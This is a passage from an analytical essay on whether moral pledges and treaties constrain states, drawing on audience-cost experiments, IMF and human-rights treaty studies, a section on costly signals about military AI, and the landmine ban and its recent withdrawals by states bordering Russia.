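Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that this gap mixes two reactions. Some people punish the leader for being inconsistent, while others punish the leader for threatening force at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. Suppose 60% of respondents approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and 40% of one who makes a threat and backs down. The audience cost looks like 20 points, but only 10 of them are for inconsistency.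 Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

People may also dislike inconsistency for reasons other than their country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* describes a test in which some Americans read about their own president and others read about the leader of a named foreign country. If Americans punished empty threats only to protect America's reputation, they would have no reason to punish a foreign leader for one. They disapproved of both leaders for making empty threats. The audience cost was smaller for the foreign leader, but almost entirely because respondents also thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out. This weakly supports the idea that moral promises bind leaders, since a general dislike of leaders who back down could extend beyond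 threats.

Party loyalty does not seem to cancel the effect. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats (*Is There a Trump Effect?*).

A moral commitment to give up a weapon is a promise of restraint, and the evidence on such promises is thinner. In American experiments, presidents who enter a conflict after promising to stay out lose support too, though less than those who back down from a threat. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

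The findings on moral language itself are less encouraging. In *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, Bassan-Nygate told American respondents about an invented country that violated human rights and varied whether the US government criticized it. Those who read about the criticism approved more of their government and saw it as more committed to human rights. They also became modestly more willing to support human rights violations in the United States. In a second experiment, respondents rewarded the government for criticizing even an American ally. On this evidence, moral speech gives a government goodwill that makes its own misconduct easier to get away with, which would lower h. But criticizing others is different from making a promise, and these respondents were not judging a government that had broken its word.

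Governments also defend themselves when they break a rule. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, propose that leaders who violate international law try to protect their image at home, which consists of morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A leader who looks less lawful might compensate by looking more loyal, for example by presenting the breach as support for an ally under attack. The h that matters for the threshold is the one that remains after the government has defended itself.

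### Why the penalty is hard to find in real crises

Respondents in a survey read about the promise and the retreat within minutes of each other. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that news coverage makes the contradiction so obvious, and they looked for audience costs in crises after 1945. Using an existing catalogue, they sorted the crises involving the United States by how clear the threat was and reviewed those of other democracies less formally. They then looked more closely at cases that the theory should explain easily, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, in which a clear ultimatum came with a show of force. They found hardly any sign of audience costs. They also found no clear example of what would have been the best evidence, a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out.

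They give four reasons. Leaders rarely make threats that leave no way out, and prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Voters also care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened do not follow the domestic politics of democracies as closely as the theory requires.

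The Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation between Britain and France over the upper Nile, shows how easily observers can mistake an effect of a hard line for its cause. When the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, observers thought it had locked itself in. But the public had been furious as soon as it learned of the French advance, and hardliners in the cabinet were already pressing the prime minister to stand firm. The government committed itself publicly because of the hard line, so that commitment can't explain it.

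Defenders of audience costs reply that an effective penalty is not observed, because states for which p × h exceeds g keep their word and nobody punishes them. The states that break their word are those that expected light punishment, and a historian who studies only those cases will conclude that the penalty is small. Snyder and Borghard answer that the theory depends on leaders risking punishment, and that some leaders do fail to carry out threats, with consequences that historians can observe.

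Fearon's model doesn't settle the dispute. Leaders in the model never bluff, but Fearon conceded that real leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down.

The defenders' reply is fair, but it makes the penalty almost impossible to measure in crises where leaders choose their threats with care. A better test needs a promise made in calm conditions, after which the gain from breaking it jumps for reasons outside the government's control. Promises to give up a weapon fit better than threats because they last for years. Snyder and Borghard studied only threats and took no position on promises.

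Their finding that voters put substance first suggests that the gain from breaking a promise (g) and the penalty for breaking it (h) do not move independently. When a neighbour becomes dangerous, a forbidden weapon becomes more useful, and frightened voters become readier to forgive a government that buys it. Suppose g rises from 10 to 12. If p = 0.5 and h stays at 30, the expected penalty is 15 and the state keeps its word. If the same danger cuts h to 20, the expected penalty falls to 10 and the state breaks its word.

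### What a costly signal about AI would look like

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in an October 2023 report, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The report used four kinds of cost, Fearon's two and two others.

| Signal | When the state pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
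| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

Some of these examples are weaker than they appear in the table. A vote for a non-binding resolution constrains a state only if some later act would visibly contradict it, and most resolutions on military AI forbid very little. Accounting for chips is more promising because the state pays for it every year and the records make it easier for others to catch a breach, which raises p.

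CSET also warned that American promotion of "democratic AI", which builds human rights and privacy into the technology, could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. That diplomatic risk would also give the signal its value, because moral language commits a government only if others could accuse it of hypocrisy.

Patell and Guest consider a much harder case, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states. Rivals who feared this might attack first, so the United States would benefit from convincing them that it would hold back.

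A public promise would probably not be enough. If breaking it were worth 1,000 points and the chance of being caught were 50%, the penalty for being caught, h, would have to exceed 2,000 points to deter it. The penalty might also shrink in such a case, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gained by it, and other governments might have few means left to punish the United States. Later leaders would also have to keep the promise, and rivals may suspect that overwhelming power would change the intentions of whoever held it.

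Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint for another reason. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 points to a restrained United States and 50 to an aggressive one, which would use the time to secure its advantage. The aggressive one would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so accepting it would not show which type the United States is.

Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its commitment. This doesn't depend on angry voters, but the deposit would have to outweigh the gain from breaking the commitment. They also consider removing the option altogether, by building AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. Rivals would then need to verify that the known systems are limited and that no secret ones exist. Verifying the limits is difficult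 because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Ruling out secret systems could require tracking much of the country's computing power.

A more modest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. This would be a signal even if officials could get around the text, and institutional rules could make the text harder to change. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure will be enough, but they think several together might be. Rivals will not be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would abuse it, so making them somewhat less afraid may be enough.

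Autonomous drones offer a much smaller gain than this, so the penalty for breaking a pledge about them need not be enormous. The main difficulty is p, because outsiders can't tell from a strike whether a person chose the target. A government that wanted others to believe its pledge could list the functions it will not deploy and let inspectors examine its software and strike records. It would lose some military secrecy, but a government that meant to cheat would lose much more by allowing the same inspections.

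## The case that moral language shows what a state already intended

Moral language could reassure a government's neighbours without changing anything the government does, if the states that use it are mostly those that already meant to comply. Inspections of drone software could also reassure neighbours without changing a government's conduct. Political scientists have tested whether commitments screen states in this way mainly by studying treaties, because ratification has a date and researchers can compare conduct before and after it.

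### Easy promises are easy to keep

In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but doubted this showed that treaties change what states do.

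Downs and colleagues imagined a school board member who cuts rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts, and finds that her orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A record of compliance is therefore informative only if we know how hard the treaty was to keep. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

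They illustrate the point with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a cheat can expect two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating, so they need longer retaliation. Even with permanent retaliation, the treaty in this example could not cut tariffs by more than about 37%. States unwilling to punish each other for long will therefore sign shallow treaties and then keep them.

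Arms control offers some support. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at the existing level, and the next one allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. By contrast, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s set real limits on warships, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The START agreement at the end of the Cold War is harder to interpret. It cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, and nobody knows how many warheads it would otherwise have kept.

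Most declarations on military AI are shallow in this sense. If a state affirms that international law applies to AI and then complies, its compliance doesn't show how it would treat a ban on a weapon it wanted.

### How much of the effect was there before the signature

Screening affects who joins a treaty as well as how deep its terms are. The most thorough argument about screening by membership concerns a rule with no moral content. Under Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a member promises to let its residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current bills. Members accept the obligation voluntarily and cannot formally take it back.

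Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 countries over an average of 20 years each. After accounting for growth, trade shocks and other economic conditions, Simmons estimated that a country that had not accepted the article had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had. Two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, the gap widened from 18 points to about 27. Simmons attributed the gap to reputation, since investors would distrust a government that broke a public legal promise.

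Using the same data, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the improvement came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing, so they were already behaving like signatories by then. This is partly because IMF staff encourage members to remove restrictions before urging them to make the commitment.

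Simmons had controlled for conditions that researchers can measure. A government's belief in open markets is harder to measure, and it could lead a country both to sign and to leave payments alone. To allow for such hidden causes, von Stein estimated equations of roughly this form:

- A state signs if wγ + μ is greater than zero.
- A state restricts payments if xβ + ε is greater than zero.

Here w and x are measured conditions such as economic growth, γ and β are their estimated weights, and μ and ε capture everything unmeasured. If a belief in open markets raises μ and lowers ε, the two are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression attributes the belief's effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 among signatories. After adjusting for it, she found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had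 lifted them and by almost nothing after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the ordinary method had found.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that states do not sign at random. They added that their own theory requires this, because investors would learn nothing from a promise that any government might make. But a treaty that screens out insincere governments can also constrain those that sign. A government that signed sincerely may later face an unforeseen temptation to break the treaty and resist because its reputation is at stake.

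They also questioned the statistics. One variable in the selection equation marked the years after a country had signed, so it almost fully predicted whether the country signed, and they showed that such a model cannot produce reliable estimates. They reran the model assuming no hidden selection. One year after the last restriction, the estimated effect was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the model corrected for selection, so the correction removed only 3.5 points. Most of the difference from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

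Simmons and Hopkins then tried to match 66 signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. As rough measures of a government's commitment to open markets, they included whether it let capital move freely and whether it belonged to the world trade body. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66.

| Study | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
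|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured conditions | 18 points on average, about 27 at the peak |
| von Stein | Also models hidden causes of signing | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Compares matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also can't rule out a hidden cause that the proxies miss. And it excluded about a third of the signatories because no non-signatory resembled them closely enough, and these may well be the countries that were going to comply anyway. There is still a fair case that the commitment constrained governments in the first year or two, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. There is little doubt that signatories differed from other states before they signed.

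### When the worst offenders sign

Investors watch currency rules closely and can move their money elsewhere. Few outsiders can put similar pressure on a government that mistreats its own citizens, so human rights treaties are closer to moral declarations. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) covers 166 countries over nearly 40 years, using measures of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament.

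Many of the worst offenders joined human rights treaties, but few would have if only states that meant to comply had joined. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47% of those in one of the worst categories. Hathaway has named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties to the UN torture convention with documented records of severe abuse.

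The torture convention also has an optional clause, Article 21, under which a state lets other governments file complaints against it. Hathaway's figures for countries that were at least fairly democratic show how differently governments treated the convention and this clause. A rating of 1 means the least torture and 5 the most, and each percentage covers many countries over many years.

| Torture rating | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted the complaints clause |
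|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | 51% | 2% |

Suppose an observer thinks a country is equally likely to belong in the top row or the bottom one. Learning that it ratified the convention barely changes those odds, because the figures for the two rows, 49% and 51%, are nearly the same. Learning that it accepted the complaints clause raises the chance that it belongs in the top row to about 95%. But after Hathaway controlled for factors such as wealth, war and democracy, countries that accepted the clause tortured no less than expected. Accepting the clause was a good guide to which governments would refrain from torture, but there is no sign that it made them refrain. This is the pattern to expect when a commitment screens governments and does little else.

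Hathaway found no treaty whose ratification was reliably linked to better conduct, and several whose ratification was linked to worse conduct. Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that joined the Genocide Convention or the convention on women's political rights did somewhat better than expected, but those that joined the torture convention did worse. Most of the positive results disappeared when the analysis included less complete democracies.

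Her explanation is that governments win approval for joining, while few people check what they do next. Joining may even relieve pressure for real reform. She does not conclude that treaties cause abuse, because governments with worse records may be keener to join, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. Later researchers looked for rewards that governments receive for ratifying and found very little evidence of any, which weakens the idea that states ratify mainly to get them.

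In later work on the same treaties, Simmons sorted governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value what the treaty says and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers, or "false positives", join for credit or to quiet their critics for a while. "False negatives" agree with the treaty but fail to ratify it, perhaps because a president who supports it can't find the votes in the legislature. Both false positives and false negatives make ratification less informative. Suppose 100 governments will comply and 100 will not. If 30 of the compliers are false negatives and 35 of the others ratify strategically, 70 of the 105 ratifiers will comply. Ratification then raises a government's estimated chance of complying from 50% to 67%, whereas perfect sorting would raise it to 100%.

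Even this modest expectation can fail for dictatorships. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, model a ruler who signs the convention and then deliberately breaks it as a message to opponents at home. Signing exposes the ruler to prosecution for torture after losing power, so continuing to torture shows the opposition that the ruler is determined to keep power by force. The model predicts that heavy torturers are more likely to sign than light ones, and that regimes that sign last longer and face less opposition. Their data supported the predictions about survival and opposition.

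A rival explanation accounts for the same pattern without assuming any threat. Dictators who allow several political parties face more open dissent, and therefore torture more, than those who allow none. The parties also press them for concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to make. On either account, dictatorships that sign can be expected to torture more than those that don't. The same moral commitment can predict opposite behavior depending on who makes it, so an observer who pools democracies and dictatorships may find no relationship because the opposite relationships cancel out.

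### Promises about arms sales

Pledges about arms exports are easier to check against conduct than most human rights pledges, because a government that says it will not arm abusive regimes either ships weapons to them or doesn't. In 1997, Britain's new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, promised a foreign policy with an ethical dimension, and arms sales became the usual test of that promise.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The Organized Hypocrisy of Ethical Foreign Policy*, compared this kind of commitment with arms exports by Britain, France, Germany and the United States after the Cold War. These governments generally did not sell fewer weapons to autocracies or to states that abused human rights, so their language about rights was a poor guide to which customers they would turn away. Because all four used such language, the comparison cannot show whether exporters who avoid it behave worse.

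Erickson (2015), in *Dangerous Trade*, asks why governments that profit from arms exports support the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires exporters to consider whether a buyer might use the weapons for serious abuses. Erickson argues that governments wanted other governments to see them as responsible. Many supported the treaty without intending to change much, and they became more cautious about exports mainly when a scandal threatened them at home.

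If this is right, a commitment to responsible exports shows that a state cares about its standing abroad, but not that it intends to sell less. An observer could better predict sales by asking whether journalists and members of parliament can find out about a shipment and embarrass ministers over it. In the terms used earlier, such scrutiny raises p, the chance of being caught, and h, the damage from being caught. The same exporter could therefore be restrained in one decade and not in the next without changing its official language.

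### What happens when circumstances change

On the screening account, moral language only reveals what a state intended when it spoke. If so, it should predict conduct only while the reasons for that intention last, whereas words that bind would constrain the state even after those reasons change. In the IMF case, von Stein concludes that once the reasons change, the commitment "appears to have little constraining power".

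The secure and threatened states in the earlier example show how suddenly a good predictor could fail. Of the 100 states that condemned the weapon, 80 were secure, and 78 of the 100 refrained. Now suppose that a war makes 60 of the secure states threatened. If secure states still refrain 90% of the time and threatened ones 30%, then 18 of the 20 remaining secure states and 24 of the 80 threatened states will refrain. Restraint among the condemners falls from 78% to 42%, the earlier rate among states that had said nothing. If condemning the weapon had also constrained them, more than 42 would refrain.

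That calculation assumes that a state's words reveal its circumstances, but they may reveal something more lasting. A government whose voters find a weapon repugnant is more likely to keep rejecting it in a crisis than one that rejects it because it has no enemies, although the two may give the same speech. The IMF data hint at such lasting differences, since countries that eventually signed imposed fewer restrictions than those that never did, even more than four years before signing. What a signature reveals about these differences could still hold after a shock.

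Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) tested the forecast directly in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*. They argued that a country's preferences change when its executive shifts left or right, and that earlier studies of Article VIII had left this out. Using matched countries, they found that the commitment constrained governments less after a shift from right to left. But it still had a significant effect, which does not fit the stronger claim that hardly any constraint remains once the original conditions have gone.

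Their finding is good evidence against a pure screening account of IMF rules, because the governments tested were not the ones whose intentions the signature had revealed. It applies less easily to weapons pledges. A left-wing government that restricts currency payments upsets investors, who can respond within days, whereas a government that abandons a weapons pledge under threat of invasion may have its allies' approval. An election is also a milder change than a war on the border, and the landmine ban provides a test under that kind of pressure.

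Recording the conditions in which a state spoke, along with what it said, is useful for predicting its conduct. A pledge from a government at peace, led by a party that dislikes the weapon, deserves less weight once either condition changes.

### Whether a sincere promise can still change something

The main objection to the screening view is that it assumes a government's intentions alone determine what the state later does. Simmons argues that treaties matter because they give power to people inside a country who want the rule enforced. Ratification can push a neglected issue up the government's agenda. Judges gain a text to cite, and campaigners can demand something their government has already agreed to. This can happen even when leaders signed in good faith, because sincere leaders have other priorities and eventually leave office.

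A government that sincerely opposes autonomous weapons might ratify a ban and make their use a crime under national law. Because it would not have used them anyway, comparing its conduct just before and after ratification would show no effect. But if a new defence minister wants the weapons ten years later, the minister must ask parliament to repeal the law, and may face a court challenge and a public argument that would not otherwise have happened. Ratification therefore revealed the first government's intention and also made it harder for a later government to act differently.

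Defenders of screening answer that courts and campaigns strong enough to hold a government to a treaty exist mostly in countries that would have behaved well without it, and that the same campaigners often persuaded the government to ratify in the first place. What benefits Hathaway found were largely confined to full democracies. That is consistent with screening, but it is equally consistent with Simmons's account, in which a treaty needs free courts and active citizens to have any effect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare countries that had similar courts and campaigns but differed in whether they had ratified, and follow them through a change of government.

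The objection is also stronger for treaties than for moral language. A speech to the UN creates no law for a judge to apply or a minister to repeal, though critics can still quote it back, as the EU's reluctant members discovered over enlargement. In the debates on autonomous weapons, most states have so far offered speeches and votes, which leave very little in domestic law to hold a later government to the same position.

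## Do commitments hold under threat? The landmine ban

The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty went much further than speeches and votes. For an openly moral reason, they gave up a weapon that many of their armies owned and destroyed their stocks. For more than twenty years, few of them had cause to regret it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then made mines look useful again to the states nearest Russia, although the treaty had not changed. The ban can therefore test, as crisis threats could not, whether states keep a promise made in calm conditions when it later comes under strain.

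### How the ban came about and what its parties did

By the mid-1990s, talks on mines under the CCW had produced only modest limits, because the states that used mines most could block anything stronger. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. He ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada worked with campaigners and a coalition of like-minded small and middle powers, deliberately bypassing UN forums that required consensus. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban. It entered into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

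In the preamble, the parties say they want to end the suffering caused by mines that kill or maim hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians. They promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids, so the ban applies in war as well as in peace. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations, so no party could exempt its own border. Outsiders may struggle to find a hidden minefield, but once they find one, they will have little doubt that it breaks the treaty.

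Most parties did what they had promised. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, totaling more than 55 million mines, and 32 parties that have cleared every known minefield. Croatia finished clearing its minefields in early 2026, after almost 30 years of work. Human Rights Watch (2024) also credited the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers" in a statement dated 20 November 2024, the day the United States announced its first transfer of the mines to Ukraine.

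Parties have rarely breached the treaty. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline. Both still hold mines, although Greece sent some to Croatia for destruction in 2025. Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border since July 2025, which Cambodia denies.

Mine clearance slowed in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 22 parties cleared 388.3 square kilometres that year, 18% less than in 2024. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, gives only 163 square kilometres for 2025, based on a different survey. The surveys evidently count differently, but both recorded a fall.

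Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether parties to the landmine ban comply with it. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the ban.

New use by governments is a better measure. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names five governments that the Monitor found to have used antipersonnel mines recently. Four of them (Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran) are among the 35 states outside the treaty, or about 11%, and one (Ukraine) is among the 162 inside it, or 0.6%. Membership alone is therefore a good indication of whether a state is likely to use mines. But the states that joined may have been the ones that had little use for mines.

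### What a signature added in countries with civil wars

In *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2017) looked for an effect of the treaty in countries with armed rebels, where keeping it was hardest. Rebels can't join a treaty between states, so since 2000 the non-governmental organization Geneva Call has instead asked them to sign a "deed of commitment", which bans the use, production and transfer of mines and provides for verification missions.

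The study models signing as a game between a government and a rebel group. The government first decides whether to sign the Mine Ban Treaty, and the rebels then decide whether to sign the deed. If only the rebels have signed, the government gets a second chance to sign. Each signatory then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to comply. A government that signs first earns praise, worth r. It earns nothing for signing after the rebels, and it loses 2r if it refuses the second chance.

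A state that gives up mines loses military strength w, and its enemy gains the same amount. A signatory that lays mines anyway expects a penalty c, so it keeps its commitment when c is greater than w. This is the earlier threshold with w in place of g and c in place of p × h.

Each player is either "nice" or "mean", and its opponent doesn't know which. For a nice player, the penalty for breaking its word (c) is twice the military cost of keeping it (w), so it always complies after signing. For a mean player, c is half of w, so it never does. These definitions come from the appendix of the accepted manuscript. The main text swaps them by mistake, since a player would gain by breaking its word if the penalty were only half the military cost. The same error reverses some of the predictions about what each side believes about the other. The team tested those predictions using violence against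 civilians as a sign of a mean opponent, and found no significant effect.

Suppose mines are worth 10 to a government, and the rebels value their own mines so much that they will never sign.

| Praise for signing (r) | Government that would comply | Government that would cheat | What observers learn from a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Signs and gains 2 | Signs and gains 7 | Nothing |
| 7 | Refuses, since signing would lose it 3 | Signs and gains 2 | The government will cheat |
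| 4 | Refuses, since signing would lose it 6 | Refuses, since signing would lose it 1 | Nobody signs |

When praise is worth 7, the honest government doesn't sign because it would have to keep its promise, while the dishonest one signs for the praise, breaks its promise and accepts the smaller penalty. A signature in this range predicts a breach, as it did for dictatorships that joined the torture convention.

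Rebels can also sign first. Suppose mines are worth 10 to the government and 8 to the rebels, praise is worth 6, and each side thinks the other is 90% likely to keep its word. The rebels expect to gain 9 from the government's restraint and give up at most 8. The government prefers to wait, because it expects to gain 7.2 from the rebels' restraint but only 6 from signing first. Something similar happened in Sudan, where the main southern rebel movement signed in October 2001 and the government joined the treaty two years later. The rebels had already stopped using mines by then, so signing may have changed their behavior little.

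Gleditsch and colleagues then compared each government with each armed group it faced, year by year from 2000 to 2009, in the twenty or so countries where Geneva Call was working. Their measure of mine use is rough because it includes improvised bombs and devices that a fighter sets off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban.

In a simple statistical model, governments that had joined the treaty used mines less. If a government would otherwise have had a 50% chance of using them, membership would cut that chance to about 26%. Gleditsch and colleagues then modelled the government's signature, the rebels' signature and mine use together, to allow for unmeasured causes that might influence all three. The effect was no longer statistically significant, and they conclude that it disappears.

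That conclusion is a little too strong. The estimate hardly changed, since the same government's chance would now fall to about 29%. But the uncertainty nearly doubled, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 62%. These data therefore can't show whether the treaty restrained governments.

A government's record was a much better guide. Governments that had used mines after 1997, before Geneva Call began work in their region, were less likely to join and far more likely to use mines later. The difference in later use is about as large as the difference between an 11% and an 89% chance. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* points out that a history of not using mines may explain both why a government joined and why it complied.

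The team also cites a sceptical argument that most parties held no mines when they ratified. Current figures don't support this, since 94 countries had stocks to destroy. But having a stockpile doesn't show that an army still wanted its mines.

The results for rebels were the opposite. Signing the deed made no difference in the simple model, but it clearly reduced mine use once the model accounted for who signs. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest this may be because rebels rarely get formal international recognition, or because they are especially vulnerable to monitoring. The first would mean that rebels lose more by breaking the deed (a higher h), and the second that others are more likely to notice (a higher p). Few governments need the recognition, and the Mine Ban Treaty relies mostly on self-reporting by its parties.

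Democracies were more likely than other governments to use mines, although the team had expected voters to punish mine use. Governments also used fewer mines as more states joined the treaty. A spreading stigma could explain this, but membership grew throughout the period, so the model can't separate its effect from those of other changes in those years.

No government left the treaty during the years studied, so the estimates combine the decision to join with the decision to stay. They also come from a period when staying was easy for most parties.

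### The parties next to Russia

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first states to give notice of withdrawal from the landmine ban treaty. The seven parties that bordered Russia and regarded it as a threat responded very differently from the other parties.

| State | Joined | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1998 | Still a party |
| Lithuania | 2003 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
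| Estonia | 2004 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
| Ukraine | 2005 | A party that claims to have suspended its obligations |
| Finland | 2012 | Out since 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | Out since 20 February 2026 |

Of the 166 parties to the landmine ban in 2025, 161 (97%) stayed. Among the seven for which landmines had become most attractive, only Norway both stayed and continued to accept its obligations. A forecast that parties would keep their promise was therefore right for nearly all of them, but wrong for six of those seven.

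These governments gave security reasons for leaving. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland's government gave similar grounds in April. None of them argued that mines had become less cruel or that the original moral reason had been wrong. The four ministers promised to keep protecting civilians under international humanitarian law, and Finland and Lithuania reaffirmed the treaty's humanitarian aims as they left it. Their moral language was therefore much the same when they left as when they joined, although their policy had reversed.

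An observer would have had more warning from the dates when states joined. Norway joined within a year of the signing ceremony, whereas Poland signed in 1997 and took fifteen years to ratify. Finland stayed out for over a decade because its army relied on mines to defend a long land border. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO and the EU, when good standing with western governments mattered greatly to them. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that states that hesitate to give up a weapon are more likely to want it back later.

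Poland now plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to make one million from 2028, according to figures from Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organization, reported by Teknisk Ukeblad. Finland's million is about the number it had reported destroying by 2015. Destroying the stockpile delayed Finland's rearmament but did not stop it from leaving the treaty. The first new mines are due six years after the invasion that prompted the decision.

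Some specialists doubt that the military gain justifies this. Garbino and Anctil Avoine, in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, argue that antipersonnel mines do little against a modern army, which can breach or bypass a minefield unless defenders watch it and cover it with fire. Large minefields did not stop the offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 or in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. They add that armies can legally use mines that a soldier detonates by wire. Ukraine's foreign ministry, by contrast, says that Russia's mass use of mines has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage".

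What governments believed about mines matters more for predicting their conduct than who is right. Garbino and Anctil Avoine suspect that the departing states mainly wanted to show they would do whatever it took to deter an attack. If so, leaving was itself a signal to Russia, and it had some credibility because a minefield along the border would endanger a state's own citizens most.

The treaty's drafters wanted the ban to hold during war, so a state at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends. This rule may also have encouraged these states to leave early, because a government that wants to use landmines against an invasion must complete its withdrawal before the invasion begins.

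### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the treaty in time to use mines lawfully. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, a step the treaty does not provide for. Landmine Monitor (2025) called the attempt unlawful. At their next annual meeting, the other parties reaffirmed that Ukraine remained bound.

Ukraine had begun to depart from the treaty before it announced the suspension. Its forces faced serious allegations in 2022 of scattering small PFM mines around Izium, a city then under Russian occupation. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reported in December 2025 that the investigation was still going on. After the US transfers of late 2024, news reports showed Ukrainian soldiers handling the American mines. Posts from military units suggested that people in Ukraine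 were also making mines.

In a later statement to the treaty's parties, Human Rights Watch was still cautious about the evidence, saying such acts would be clear violations if confirmed. It could not tell how widely Ukraine was using mines. By November 2026 *Landmine Monitor* had concluded that Ukraine was using them. Ukraine had also stopped submitting the annual reports in which parties account for their stockpiles.

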